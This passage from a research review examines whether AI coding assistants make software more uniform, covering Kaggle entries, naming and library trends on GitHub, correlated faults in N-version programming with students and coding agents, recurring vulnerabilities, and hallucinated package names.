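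Most of Burtch's data come from before agents could compete well by themselves. Jin and colleagues report that the best agent's medal rate on a set of past Kaggle contests rose from 17% in late 2024 to over 60% in early 2026. Some agents may have had access to solutions to the contests they were attempting, and this concern contributed to a pause in new entries to the ranking of agents on those contests. In March 2026, three agents wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments to help win a live practice contest, a type that Burtch excluded, according to NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding*. Repeating Burtch's analysis on contests from 2027 would be a good test of the delegation explanation, which predicts that calls to learning algorithms will start to converge.

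### Why ordinary software may differ

Contestants decide whether to publish their code, and those with a chance of a prize have reason to keep a promising method private until the deadline, so the public entries may underrepresent the most original work. Burtch found no significant change around ChatGPT's release in the share of contestants who publish, which makes it less likely that publication explains the trends. Who publishes, or which work they choose to share, could still have changed.

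Contests also reward people for beating the standard solution. A company that needs an ordinary sales forecast gains little from an unusual method, and its engineers may accept the first method that works. Burtch expects approaches to converge more in such routine work. But contestants all work on the same narrow task and can read one another's public code, which should make their solutions more alike than those of unconnected companies.

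The measures of approach are also limited because both embeddings come from models designed for search. Burtch notes that embeddings based on how programs run, or on whether they do the same job, might give different results.

### Similar entries and scores on hidden data

During a contest, Kaggle shows contestants how their entries score on one part of the test data. The final ranking uses another part, which stays hidden until the end. A team that keeps adjusting its model to raise the visible score may fit quirks of the visible data and do worse on the hidden part. Bönisch and Losaria put the typical gap between the two scores at 5% to 10% of the range of visible scores.

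Burtch found that, across 129 contests, scores fell further on average when submissions were more similar (p = 0.02). The analysis measured the drop only among teams that had published no code, so no entry counted towards both similarity and the drop. The association came mainly from severe drops, which were about twice as common in the most uniform contests. The typical uniform contest did no worse than the typical varied one.

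The M5 forecasting contest, which predates ChatGPT, illustrates how a shared method can fail. Contestants predicted Walmart sales. Bönisch and Losaria describe how many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by about 1.02 to 1.05 because sales had risen every June. Sales did not follow that pattern in the June that decided the contest. Some of the leading teams fell sharply in the rankings, while others that had avoided the adjustment climbed 1,000 to 5,000 places.

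Burtch's association is weak evidence about AI because only 7% of the variation in text distance and 3% in approach distance occurred over time. The rest came from differences between contests, and some tasks may lead to both similar entries and large drops. For instance, a very small dataset can limit which methods make sense and also make the visible scores unreliable.

It is also unclear which kind of similarity matters. Large drops were somewhat more strongly associated with similar approaches than with similar text, but the two kinds of similarity usually occur together, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If the approach matters rather than the text, the convergence in names and data loading would do little to make large drops more common.

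Similarity between models can even protect against one kind of overfitting. Among a hundred very different models, at least one will probably do well on the visible data by luck, but nearly identical models will all score about the same, so the best visible score is less misleading. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this and found that 66 image classifiers were similar enough for it to matter. On average, any two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. The paper compared predictions, though, and programs with similar code do not always make similar predictions.

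*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reviews earlier research on Kaggle, which found that visible scores were a very good guide to how entries would rank on hidden data. This is compatible with Burtch's result. If every team's score falls by the same amount on the hidden data, the ranking stays the same, even though the models predict less accurately than their visible scores suggested.

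## Public repositories: names, code similarity and libraries

GitHub's public repositories contain a much wider range of work than contest entries, from web services to course exercises. Studies of whether this work is converging seem to disagree, mostly because they compared different things. Tamura and Tsugawa found that names have grown more alike. Marchezan and colleagues found no consistent rise in the similarity of functions, and Daniotti and colleagues found that developers try more new libraries when they use more AI.

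### Names in new projects

Tamura and Tsugawa studied about 1.1 million GitHub projects in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, Go and Rust, created between January 2015 and September 2025. They excluded forks (copies of other projects) and very small or very large projects.

In Python, the average distance between the naming styles of projects that began in the same quarter was fairly stable for years, then fell 19.7%, from 1.389 in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.115 in the third quarter of 2025. The distance also ended lower in the other languages. TypeScript names became more varied for years before converging sharply, and Rust names changed little. JavaScript names converged in the earlier years, diverged in the early 2020s, and then converged again.

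The fall in Python coincides with the spread of AI assistants. But the first convergence in JavaScript began before assistants were common, so other changes can have the same effect.

Tamura and Tsugawa looked for a more direct link by searching the commit messages (the notes programmers attach to saved changes) of projects from September 2025. They compared projects that mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Copilot or DeepSeek with those that mentioned none of them. The table shows how many function names followed each language's usual style. Snake_case joins words with underscores (load_data), while camelCase capitalizes each word after the first (loadData).

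| Language | Usual style | Projects that mention AI | Other projects | Share of projects that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | snake_case | 80.2% | 73.2% | 4.0% |
| Rust | snake_case | 77.9% | 66.0% | 6.1% |
| Go | camelCase | 93.8% | 88.6% | 4.6% |
| Java | camelCase | 85.6% | 77.8% | 0.8% |
| JavaScript | camelCase | 84.0% | 81.0% | 1.7% |
| TypeScript | camelCase | 74.4% | 60.9% | 3.9% |

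In all six languages, the projects that mention AI follow their language's conventions more closely. Their function names are also longer, averaging 16.0 characters in Python compared with 13.7 in the other projects. If assistants cause these differences, they strengthen each language's existing conventions rather than push all languages towards one style.

However, the two groups may differ for other reasons. A message that mentions ChatGPT may describe a chatbot in the project. Because many people use assistants without saying so, the second group probably includes a lot of AI-written code, which would make the true difference larger than the table shows.

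The comparison also omits the most useful test, whether projects that mention AI resemble one another more than other projects do. Tamura and Tsugawa report each group's average style but not the spread within it. The fall in Python is large enough that, if AI explained all of it, this test should show a clear difference. Suppose half of the new Python projects in 2025 were mainly AI-written, with names centred on the same style as everyone else's, and the other half were as varied as before. To explain the whole fall, the AI-written projects would have to be only about half as far apart from one another as the rest are.

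The fall also wasn't consistently larger in languages where more projects mention AI. Rust has the highest share of such projects, yet its names changed little, possibly because its compiler already warns programmers about unconventional names, which leaves less variety to lose.

#### Longer programs and later edits

Part of the convergence could come from longer programs. Each project's style is an average over its names, and an average over more names varies less by chance. If programmers everywhere use more than one word in half of their names, two projects with ten names each will differ on average by about 18 percentage points in their share of such names, while two projects with a hundred names each will differ by about 6. If AI leads people to write longer programs, as it did in the Copilot experiment, the measured distance between projects will fall even if nobody names things differently.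 Tamura and Tsugawa's measure does not correct for this.

Tamura and Tsugawa probably also missed some of the change, because they analysed the code as it stood when they downloaded it, between July 2025 and January 2026, rather than when each project began. Among projects begun before 2025, 68% were last changed in the quarter they began. People may have revised the others with an assistant, which would make old projects look more like new ones.

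#### When a popular style becomes more popular

Research code shows a similar shift in names. In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 22,074 repositories that accompany papers posted on arXiv. In Python, the average share of function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. The models they tested also tend to use snake_case.

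A rise in snake_case does not necessarily make names more alike. If all other styles count as one, the chance that two random names share a style fell slightly, from 51.7% to 50.0%, because snake_case went from a minority to an even split. In Tamura and Tsugawa's Python projects, where snake_case was already dominant, its rise from 73.2% to 80.2% increased that chance from 61% to 68%. Xu and colleagues track average shares, not the spread between projects, so their results show that style changed but not whether projects converged.

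The evidence that AI caused the change is mixed. Xu and colleagues note that some of the trends began before language models were in wide use, though they think the models probably sped them up. All the models they tested tend to use longer variable names in C and C++, but the average name in repositories for those languages became shorter.

The share of Python repositories from fields other than computer science also fell, from 38% in the first quarter of 2025 to 13% in the second. This change can't explain the whole rise in snake_case, which grew both inside and outside computer science, but it makes the most recent combined figures less reliable.

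### Habits that collaborators share

Groups of people who work together still differ from one another, despite convergence across GitHub. Tamura and Tsugawa built a network linking people who uploaded changes to the same repository. They excluded repositories with more than 20 contributors, since people on a large project may never have dealt with each other. The largest connected part of the network contains about nine million people.

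In every language except Rust, people who had worked on the same repository generally named things more alike than people who only shared a collaborator, who in turn were more alike than people three steps apart. This order held in recent projects, even though naming differences shrank in all three groups. In Python, Java and TypeScript, the gaps between close and distant pairs also seem to have narrowed, but so did naming differences overall, so the collaboration network may matter as much as before in relative terms.

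The pattern does not prove that collaborators influence each other. People may choose partners who already work as they do, and they may reuse each other's code. The network also combines all links from 2010 to 2025, so two people who first worked together in 2025 count as close even when their projects date from 2016.

An experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that local habits could survive heavy use of AI when models revise existing human code. They tested six models on problems from the contest site Codeforces that had correct human solutions from before 2020. When a model was given only the problem, its Python program had a cosine similarity of 0.21 to 0.27 with the human solution. When it was also given that solution to revise, the similarity rose to between 0.50 and 0.85. Llama 4 Maverick's revisions were the closest to the original, and GPT-4.1's were the furthest from it.

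An assistant that edits a team's code may therefore keep much of the team's style, as the agents in *Precedent or Intent?* did. An assistant that starts from an empty file has only its defaults to follow. If so, convergence should be strongest in new projects, which Tamura and Tsugawa compare. But contest solutions are short, and Xu and colleagues asked for a revision, so an agent with more freedom might change more.

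### Functions inside established projects

Marchezan and colleagues studied older software. They began with 27,192 GitHub repositories that contained traces of coding agents, such as an agent's configuration file. They kept Java and Python projects begun before 2021 that had at least 1,000 commits, several contributors and signs of good engineering practice, which left 912. They then randomly selected 25 projects in each language. The typical project in the sample began in 2015.

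For each project, they compared functions from 2021 with functions that were new by 2024 and functions that were new by 2026. The table shows how the typical similarity within a Java project changed:

| Measure | 2021 to 2024 | 2021 to 2026 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity (CodeT5) | −0.055 | −0.052 | −0.002 |
| Syntax score | −0.044 | −0.040 | −0.004 |

The changes from 2021 were statistically significant, but those from 2024 to 2026 were not. With the other embedding model, CodeBERT, no change in Java was significant. In Python, no change was significant on any measure.

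#### What a comparison within projects can detect

The study's most important limit is that Marchezan and colleagues never compare functions from different projects. If fifty companies rebuilt their online shops around the same design, the shops could become nearly identical even while the functions within each one, such as payments, search and delivery, differed from one another as much as before, or more. The study therefore cannot detect projects becoming more alike, which is the kind of convergence that matters for the industry.

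Similarity within a project is often a sign of duplicated code. In one example from 2021, two files in the same project contain almost the same function for deleting records, one for labels and the other for comments. In a recent example, a function that looks up a workspace's identifier appears in both the main program and the tests. Programmers usually try to avoid such copies because a fault in one must be fixed in both. A fall in similarity could therefore mean that a project contains less duplication, not necessarily that its developers considered a wider range of solutions.

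#### The effect of smaller pools

The pools of functions from the later periods are also only about a tenth as large as the 2021 pool, which by itself lowers the similarity between each function and its nearest matches. If functions vary in d independent directions, a pool one tenth as large multiplies the cosine distance to the nearest matches by roughly 10^(2/d), an increase of 58% with 10 directions, 12% with 40 and 5% with 100.

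Similarity in Java fell by 0.055 from a typical value of about 0.5, which is an 11% increase in distance. Pool size alone could produce the whole fall if functions vary in about 40 directions, and nearly half of it if they vary in 100. This estimate is rough, because Marchezan and colleagues used one embedding to find the matches and others to score them, but it is enough to make the fall poor evidence that code became more varied.

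The published totals imply that the number of pairs per function also rose, from about 5 in 2021 to 13 or 14 in the later periods. If the additional pairs include more distant matches, they would further lower the similarity measured in those periods.

#### From 2024 to 2026

The 2024 and 2026 pools are almost the same size. Between them, code similarity barely changed in Java but may have risen in Python. On balance, the weighted comparisons of Python projects showed a rise in the syntax score, with an effect of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.063 after correction for multiple tests). The median CodeT5 similarity across all pairs of Python functions rose from 0.448 to 0.544, though a few large projects may account for much of that increase.

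Marchezan and colleagues studied only 25 projects per language, so they could easily have missed a moderate change in either direction. Their data provide no evidence that variety within projects grew as agents spread, and a weak sign that similarity grew in Python. Even a clear rise in either would not have shown that agents caused it. All 50 projects eventually adopted agents, so there is no comparison group, and long-lived projects also change as their contributors leave and their owners reorganise the code.

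### More libraries per developer

The strongest challenge to the claim of narrowing comes from Daniotti and colleagues, who followed individual programmers over time. They estimated how much of each person's new Python code AI had written in each quarter, and fitted

log(N + 1) = β × AI share + developer effect + quarter effect + error

where N is the number of libraries, or combinations of libraries, that the person had not used before. The developer effect removes lasting differences between people, such as curiosity, and the quarter effect removes changes that affect everyone. What remains is whether the same person explores more in quarters with more AI-written code.

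Daniotti et al. (2026), published in *Science* in January, estimate a 2.7% increase in new combinations of libraries for a developer who uses AI for 29% of their code, the estimated American average at the end of 2024. The estimate in the 2025 preprint was 3.5%. The preprint also reported a 2.2% increase for single libraries, but the main text of the *Science* version gives no updated figure. Nearly all of the increase came from experienced developers. People who had just joined GitHub used AI for more of their code (37%, compared with 27% among the most experienced), but they did not explore significantly more.

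Heavy users tried slightly more new libraries than others, which conflicts with a simple version of the narrowing claim. In the test by Twist and colleagues, each model chose only 32 to 39 different libraries. If developers just accepted those choices, heavy users should have stopped trying new libraries sooner than others. The result also holds when similar libraries are grouped into 124 broad categories, so developers were probably moving into new kinds of work and not just swapping one charting package for another.

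#### Whether developers add the same libraries

Overall variety can fall even when each developer uses more libraries. Suppose ten developers each use two libraries that nobody else uses, and then all ten add the same two popular ones. Each developer now uses four libraries instead of two, and the total rises from 20 to 22. But the effective number of libraries falls from 20 to about 13, and the chance that two randomly chosen uses involve the same library rises from 5% to 14%.

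Two details suggest that something like this is possible. The first is that the result in *Science* barely changes when Daniotti et al. count only the 5,000 most common libraries. This check rules out obscure packages as the main source of the result, but it also means that much of the exploration takes place among libraries that are already popular.

The second comes from the preprint, which separates libraries new to the developer from libraries that nobody in the data had used before. AI use was associated with more libraries new to the developer (β = 0.070) but not with significantly more that were new to everyone in the data (β = 0.018, standard error 0.014).

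The result differs for combinations of libraries. Developers who used more AI produced more pairings that were new to the whole dataset (β = 0.098). The preprint presented this as evidence that AI extends the range of what programmers do as a group, and said it contradicts the loss of collective variety that Doshi and Hauser found in stories. The published discussion drops that claim. New pairings are real additions, but counting first appearances does not show how often developers reuse them. Pairings that each occur only once add little variety if most projects come to rely on the same few.

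#### More exploration or more code

Some of the increase may reflect more output. In *Science*, the same rise in AI use went with 3.6% more commits but only 2.7% more new combinations. Developers who write more code have more chances to import something new, even if they explore no more in each piece of work. The preprint's figures, 2.4% more commits and 3.5% more new combinations, are slightly more consistent with extra exploration.

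Daniotti and colleagues also ran the regression on data from before 2022, when most of the code their classifier flagged as AI-written was a false alarm. If the method works, flagged code from that period should have no link to exploration. The estimate for new combinations was not statistically significant, but it was more than half as large as the full-period estimate (0.066 versus 0.108) and came from only a quarter as many observations. The check therefore doesn't rule out another source for part of the association. For instance, someone starting an unfamiliar kind of project may turn both to new libraries and to an assistant.

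Errors in the classifier, by contrast, probably make the estimates too small, because they blur the difference between quarters with more and less AI use.

### Concentration of packages

These results don't show whether developers as a whole now rely on fewer libraries. Answering that requires measuring each library's share of use at several dates, from before AI assistants were introduced to the present.

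*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) measures how unequally packages are used in projects built around language models. It reports a Gini coefficient of 0.63, where 0 means all packages are equally common and values near 1 mean a few account for nearly all use. Package use is therefore very unequal, but the study covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether the inequality has grown. The projects also have similar purposes, so they would share many packages even without AI coding assistants.

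A rising Gini coefficient would not necessarily mean less variety either. Suppose there are ten equally popular packages, and ten more appear, each a tenth as popular. The coefficient rises from 0 to 0.41, even though the effective number of packages rises from 10 to about 14. Two packages that split the market evenly would also score 0. The effective number is therefore the better measure for this question.

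Download counts can also rise without any new project choosing a package, because many systems download a project's packages again whenever they test or rebuild it. An agent that runs a hundred tests could add a hundred downloads. The libraries that new projects import are a better guide, particularly if researchers count each project once and compare projects of the same type. Daniotti and colleagues already record the libraries that developers add in each quarter. Calculating the effective number of libraries across all developers, alongside the range each developer uses, would bring researchers much closer to an answer for Python.

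### How the results fit together

The studies measure different layers of practice at different scales, and they provide different kinds of evidence about cause:

| Study | What it compares | Result | Evidence that AI is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamura and Tsugawa | Names in different new projects | More alike | Timing, and a link with mentions of AI |
| Xu and colleagues | Average naming style in research code over time | Style changed, spread unknown | Resemblance to models' habits, though some trends are older |
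| Marchezan and colleagues | Functions within the same project | Lower similarity in Java after 2021, no significant change in Python | None, since no project went without agents |
| Daniotti and colleagues | The same developer at different times | Slightly more new libraries | A link within each person's own history, without random assignment |

These results could all be true. An assistant starting from an empty folder may give unconnected projects the same conventional names. In an established project, it has existing code to follow, so functions there need not become more alike. An assistant that can write working code for an unfamiliar library also makes it easier for each developer to try one, even if thousands of others are trying the same one. Nobody has tested this explanation as a whole.

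The Kaggle results are consistent with the findings on names. The library results need more careful interpretation, because the libraries in different people's Kaggle entries became more alike. This doesn't contradict Daniotti and colleagues, who measured the range of libraries each person used rather than the overlap between people.

Of the four studies, Daniotti and colleagues' has the best design for isolating AI's effect, but it does not measure whether developers became more alike. Tamura and Tsugawa measure similarity between projects, but they can identify AI use only from commit messages. A much stronger test would combine the two methods by estimating how much each developer uses AI, then checking whether that person's new projects become more similar to other people's as their AI use rises.

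Such a test would still cover only names and libraries. Projects in public repositories don't share a task, so it is hard to tell whether two of them differ in approach or only in purpose, and none of the four studies compares architectures across projects. The clearest convergence in public code so far is in naming, where variety has fallen but uniformity does the least harm.

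## Whether shared suggestions produce shared faults

Two programs can share every variable name and still fail for different reasons. Similar code becomes dangerous when it contains similar faults. This can happen in two ways. Many systems may depend on one component, such as a library or a cloud service, and are all affected when it breaks. Or each system may contain its own copy of the same mistake. Burtch draws a similar distinction and cites disruptions involving Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike as examples of dependence on one component.

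A coding assistant can increase the risk of shared dependencies or of shared bugs, and sometimes it reduces one while increasing the other. If it nearly always picks Stripe for payments, more companies depend on Stripe. If it writes a cache itself instead of using Redis, the project doesn't depend on Redis but may contain the same bug as thousands of other generated caches.

### One component in many systems

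People worried about shared components long before coding assistants existed. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. *Monopolies and security* summarised the core claim at the time, which was that when everyone uses the same products, if one system is vulnerable, all are. According to EDRi, a European digital rights group, the report compared uniform operating systems to monoculture in farming and called for government intervention.

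The case for a shared component is that more people inspect it and one repair fixes it for everyone, whereas nobody maintains all the separate copies of a generated cache. Suppose each of 100 companies relies on a component that has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. On average, one company a year is affected, whether they all use the same component or 100 different ones. If they share one, and the extra inspection halves the chance of a fault, the average falls to 0.5 companies a year. But all 100 then have a 0.5% chance each year of failing together, which would practically never happen with separate components. Online shops might reasonably accept that trade-off, but hospitals in one region might not, because their patients would have nowhere else to go.

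Inspection also misses flaws. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) notes that AI tools increasingly find unknown flaws in code that people had already tested heavily. Copies of a shared product can also differ. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft decided to add "code-scrambling diversity" to Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms.

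### How correlation changes the odds

How often two programs fail together depends on how often each fails and on how closely their failures are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two programs' failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent. If two programs each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, both will fail on 0.01% of inputs. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099, or about 0.31%, which is about 31 times as high. If the programs always fail together, it is 1%.

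Correlation makes failures bunch on the same days but does not change their average number. If 100 services each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, an average of one fails per day. If the failures are independent, the daily number has a standard deviation of about 1. If every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is about 5.5, so there are more days with no failures and some days on which many services fail.

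A company with no backup and no links to other companies faces the same risk whether or not its faults are correlated with theirs. Correlation matters to anyone who uses a second program to check the first, to customers who need an alternative when one supplier fails, and to defenders if an attack that works against one system works against many.

### Programs by people who never met

Engineers have long tried to take advantage of independent failures with N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of whether such versions fail independently.

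In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it, but could consult any reference book. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program, because using the same tests might have removed faults that the programs shared. They then ran all the programs on a million random tests and compared 241 results per test with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

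Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program written across the country at Irvine failed on all of them too. Less than one shared failure would be expected by chance for that pair.

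About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake caused 71 to 206 failures in each program, but it made programs fail on the same test only eight times. Programs can also fail together because of faults that look unrelated, so counting identical mistakes in source code is a poor way to estimate how often systems will fail together.

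#### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that the experiment had used a casual process, too little testing and too small a problem. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by their critics. The inputs in that earlier experiment may have been deliberately difficult. Knight and Leveson also pointed out that the study their critics cited as contrary evidence had counted identical faults rather than coinciding failures, so it had never tested independence.

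A later NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities tested the assumption that programs fail independently and also rejected it. The evidence clearly supported Knight and Leveson on that narrow question, which was all they had claimed. It remained an open question whether stricter methods would reduce coincident failures in larger programs.

A majority vote among three of the students' programs still cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million inputs to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to roughly one.

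These students had similar training and faced the same difficult geometry, but they had no shared assistant. Evidence that AI-written programs fail in the same cases is therefore not enough to show that assistants have made shared faults more common.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to 23 models in five tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and qualified for a million random tests.

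| | Students (Knight and Leveson) | Agents (Ron and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 (22%) | 27 (56%) |
| Average failures per million tests | about 700 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Average failures when three programs vote | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often, but the correlations that Ron and colleagues report imply that 16 of the 21 programs with any failures failed on exactly the same inputs. These programs came from different tools and covered all three languages. Shared failures seem less common among the agents' programs when measured by the number of tests on which at least two programs failed, but that count doesn't reflect how many failed on each test.

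Most of the shared failures had the same cause. The program must decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much too large when the points form a long, thin triangle.

This explains why voting cut the agents' failures by only two-thirds but the students' by about 94%. If two of the three voting programs make the same mistake, the wrong answer wins. The mistake was not universal, however, since none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the entry tests failed afterwards.

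The comparison with the students is only approximate, because Ron and colleagues wrote their own test generator and reference program. The specification has also been public for decades, so the models may have seen solutions in training. In each experiment, one program accounts for more than half of all failures, so the averages depend heavily on it. Testing a single problem with one tempting mistake may also exaggerate how often agents share faults in general.

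### Contest problems and voting

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a wider test. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five languages. Most of the models were small or had newer successors. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic checks, then measured whether the rest failed the same tests.

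On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce, rising to 72% on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows. Letting five programs vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, that share was only 24%. Varying the style of the prompt made almost no difference, and no combination of models beat the best single model.

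Differences in code gave little protection against shared failures. Python programs had noticeably less similar code than those in C, C++ or Java, but their failures coincided the most. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected the faults by hand and found that the same mistake could cause different failures. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they used overall totals when the answer depended on how values were arranged on a grid.

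Some of the shared failures are due to the difficulty of the tests, because human-written programs would also tend to fail the hardest ones together. Nogueira and colleagues separated ordinary from extreme inputs but otherwise treated tests as equally difficult, and they had no human-written programs for comparison. Their results are good evidence that a second generated program is a weak check on the first, but they do not establish that generated programs share more failures than human-written ones do.

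### Different models with the same wrong answer

Outside programming, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared many more models. It examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a set of 349 models, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

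Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of the ones they do make. The evidence for code is mixed, because in the study by Nogueira and colleagues the stronger models' failures were less similar to other models' failures than the weaker models' were. Multiple-choice questions may also include a wrong answer that both people and models tend to choose, and Kim and colleagues did not compare the models' errors with people's.

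Later work shows why a second model from another company may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often pairs drawn from 15 open models accepted the same false claim, inferring each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of inferring verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This happens because the joint error rate in the formula also depends on each model's own error rate, and a less similar partner may be less accurate.

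The claims in this test were simple true-or-false statements, so the percentages are weak evidence about code review. But the correlations are close to the 0.3 in the worked example, so 0.3 is a plausible value for language models.

### Weaknesses that recur

Most of these tests look for wrong outputs. A security weakness is harder to notice because the program still does what its user wants. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* cites a finding by Chong and colleagues that generated C programs often omit defensive checks, such as making sure an index is within an array's bounds.

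Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, measured how regularly such weaknesses return. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, generated web applications, and two automatic scanners searched the code for weaknesses. The researchers then scored how often the same weakness came back:

| Where the weakness recurred | Lowest model | Highest model |
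|---|---|---|
| Other programs with the same feature, such as login | 31% | 51% |
| Reworded versions of the same request | 12% | 36% |
| Applications of the same type, such as online shops | 28% | 46% |
| Applications of a different type | 42% | 59% |

Every model scored higher across types of application than within a single type. Kordonsky and colleagues conclude that many weaknesses come from how a model generally writes code rather than from a particular type of application. The low scores for reworded requests are more reassuring, since real teams rarely word a request the same way.

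In a manual check, only 82% of one scanner's findings and 74% of the other's were genuine insecure patterns. More importantly, the study did not include applications by human programmers, who also copy insecure examples from tutorials. The study is good evidence that one model's applications share weaknesses, but not that they share more than the human-written applications they replace.

### Invented package names

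Model output sometimes includes instructions to install packages that don't exist. Usually the installation just fails. But anyone can register an unused name on the public sites that distribute packages, so an attacker could publish a harmful package under a name that models often generate. This would combine the two risks, because many projects would independently contain the same mistake and, as a result, depend on one component that an attacker controls.

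Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the packages these models recommended did not exist, and they had 205,474 different names between them. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that 81% of these invented names appeared in only one model's recommendations.

Churilov asked five newer models from four companies the same programming questions and checked every package name in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. The models invented 2,282 different names, and all five produced 104 of them. Those 104 are under 5% of the invented names but account for about 42% of all invented mentions, so a simple count of names understates how much the errors overlap across companies.

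More than half of the shared names differ from a real package's name by one character, so some may resemble people's typos. Each model answered each question only once, so the test measures agreement between models, not how reliably one model repeats an invented name. An agent that looks up a package before installing it could avoid many of these errors, but Churilov did not test agents.

Attackers have so far made little visible use of the names. About 1% were registered within roughly six months, whether or not Churilov's list had exposed them. At least one of the new packages contained malware, but researchers also register such names to keep attackers from using them. Churilov did not measure how many people installed these packages.

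### Fewer faults or more shared ones

An assistant that makes faults rarer can still make simultaneous failures more common. Suppose that two unassisted programs each fail on 1% of inputs, with a correlation of 0.1 because their authors learned from the same textbooks. An assistant then halves the failure rate but raises the correlation to 0.3:

| | Each program fails | Correlation | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
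| Without the assistant | 1% | 0.1 | 0.11% |
| With the assistant | 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.15% |
| With the assistant, if correlation stayed the same | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.05% |

The assistant benefits each company but makes a system that relies on the second program as a backup less safe. To leave the backup as safe as before, the assistant would have to cut each program's failure rate to about 0.36%.

The evidence that assistants reduce faults is encouraging but limited. Agents' programs failed about half as often as the 1986 students' programs, and in the Copilot experiment, experts judged more solutions correct when students had the assistant. Neither result covers code that professional teams maintain. The evidence on whether faults are correlated is even more limited. In Kaggle contests, the scores of more uniform entries tended to drop more on hidden data, but most of that link reflects differences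 between contests.

A direct test would give the same specification to programmers with and without an assistant, then run all their programs on the same inputs. This would produce both numbers the formula requires. The 1986 experiment shows that such a test is feasible, and the experiment with agents would need only a new group of people to become one.

None of these studies documents an incident in which one assistant's suggestion caused the same fault in many organisations. Such an incident would be hard to recognise. When CrowdStrike's software failed in July 2024, transport, police and hospital systems had trouble at the same time, and the shared cause was obvious. Companies would more likely discover copies of a coding mistake months apart, and each would repair its own. Few would have a record of whether an assistant had written the faulty line.

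## What teams, tool makers and the industry can do

Keeping choices varied takes time, so a team first has to decide where variety is worth the effort. Names, code layout and build scripts can stay uniform, since differences there mostly slow readers down. Variety is worth the effort for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as which datastore to use or how to divide a system into services, and for components whose failure would affect many systems at once.

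Suppose moving a running service to another database would take 300 hours, and comparing three databases beforehand takes two. The comparison saves time on average if it lowers the chance of a later move by more than 0.7 percentage points. Two hours of comparison could never save time on a helper function that anyone could rewrite in twenty minutes.

The same choice may be best for each service and still be dangerous for the company as a whole. If all of a company's services use one login library, a flaw in it could affect them all. Adding a second library would limit the damage but increase maintenance. The company may do better to keep one library behind an interface that makes it quick to replace.

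### Sketching first, asking for options and stating constraints

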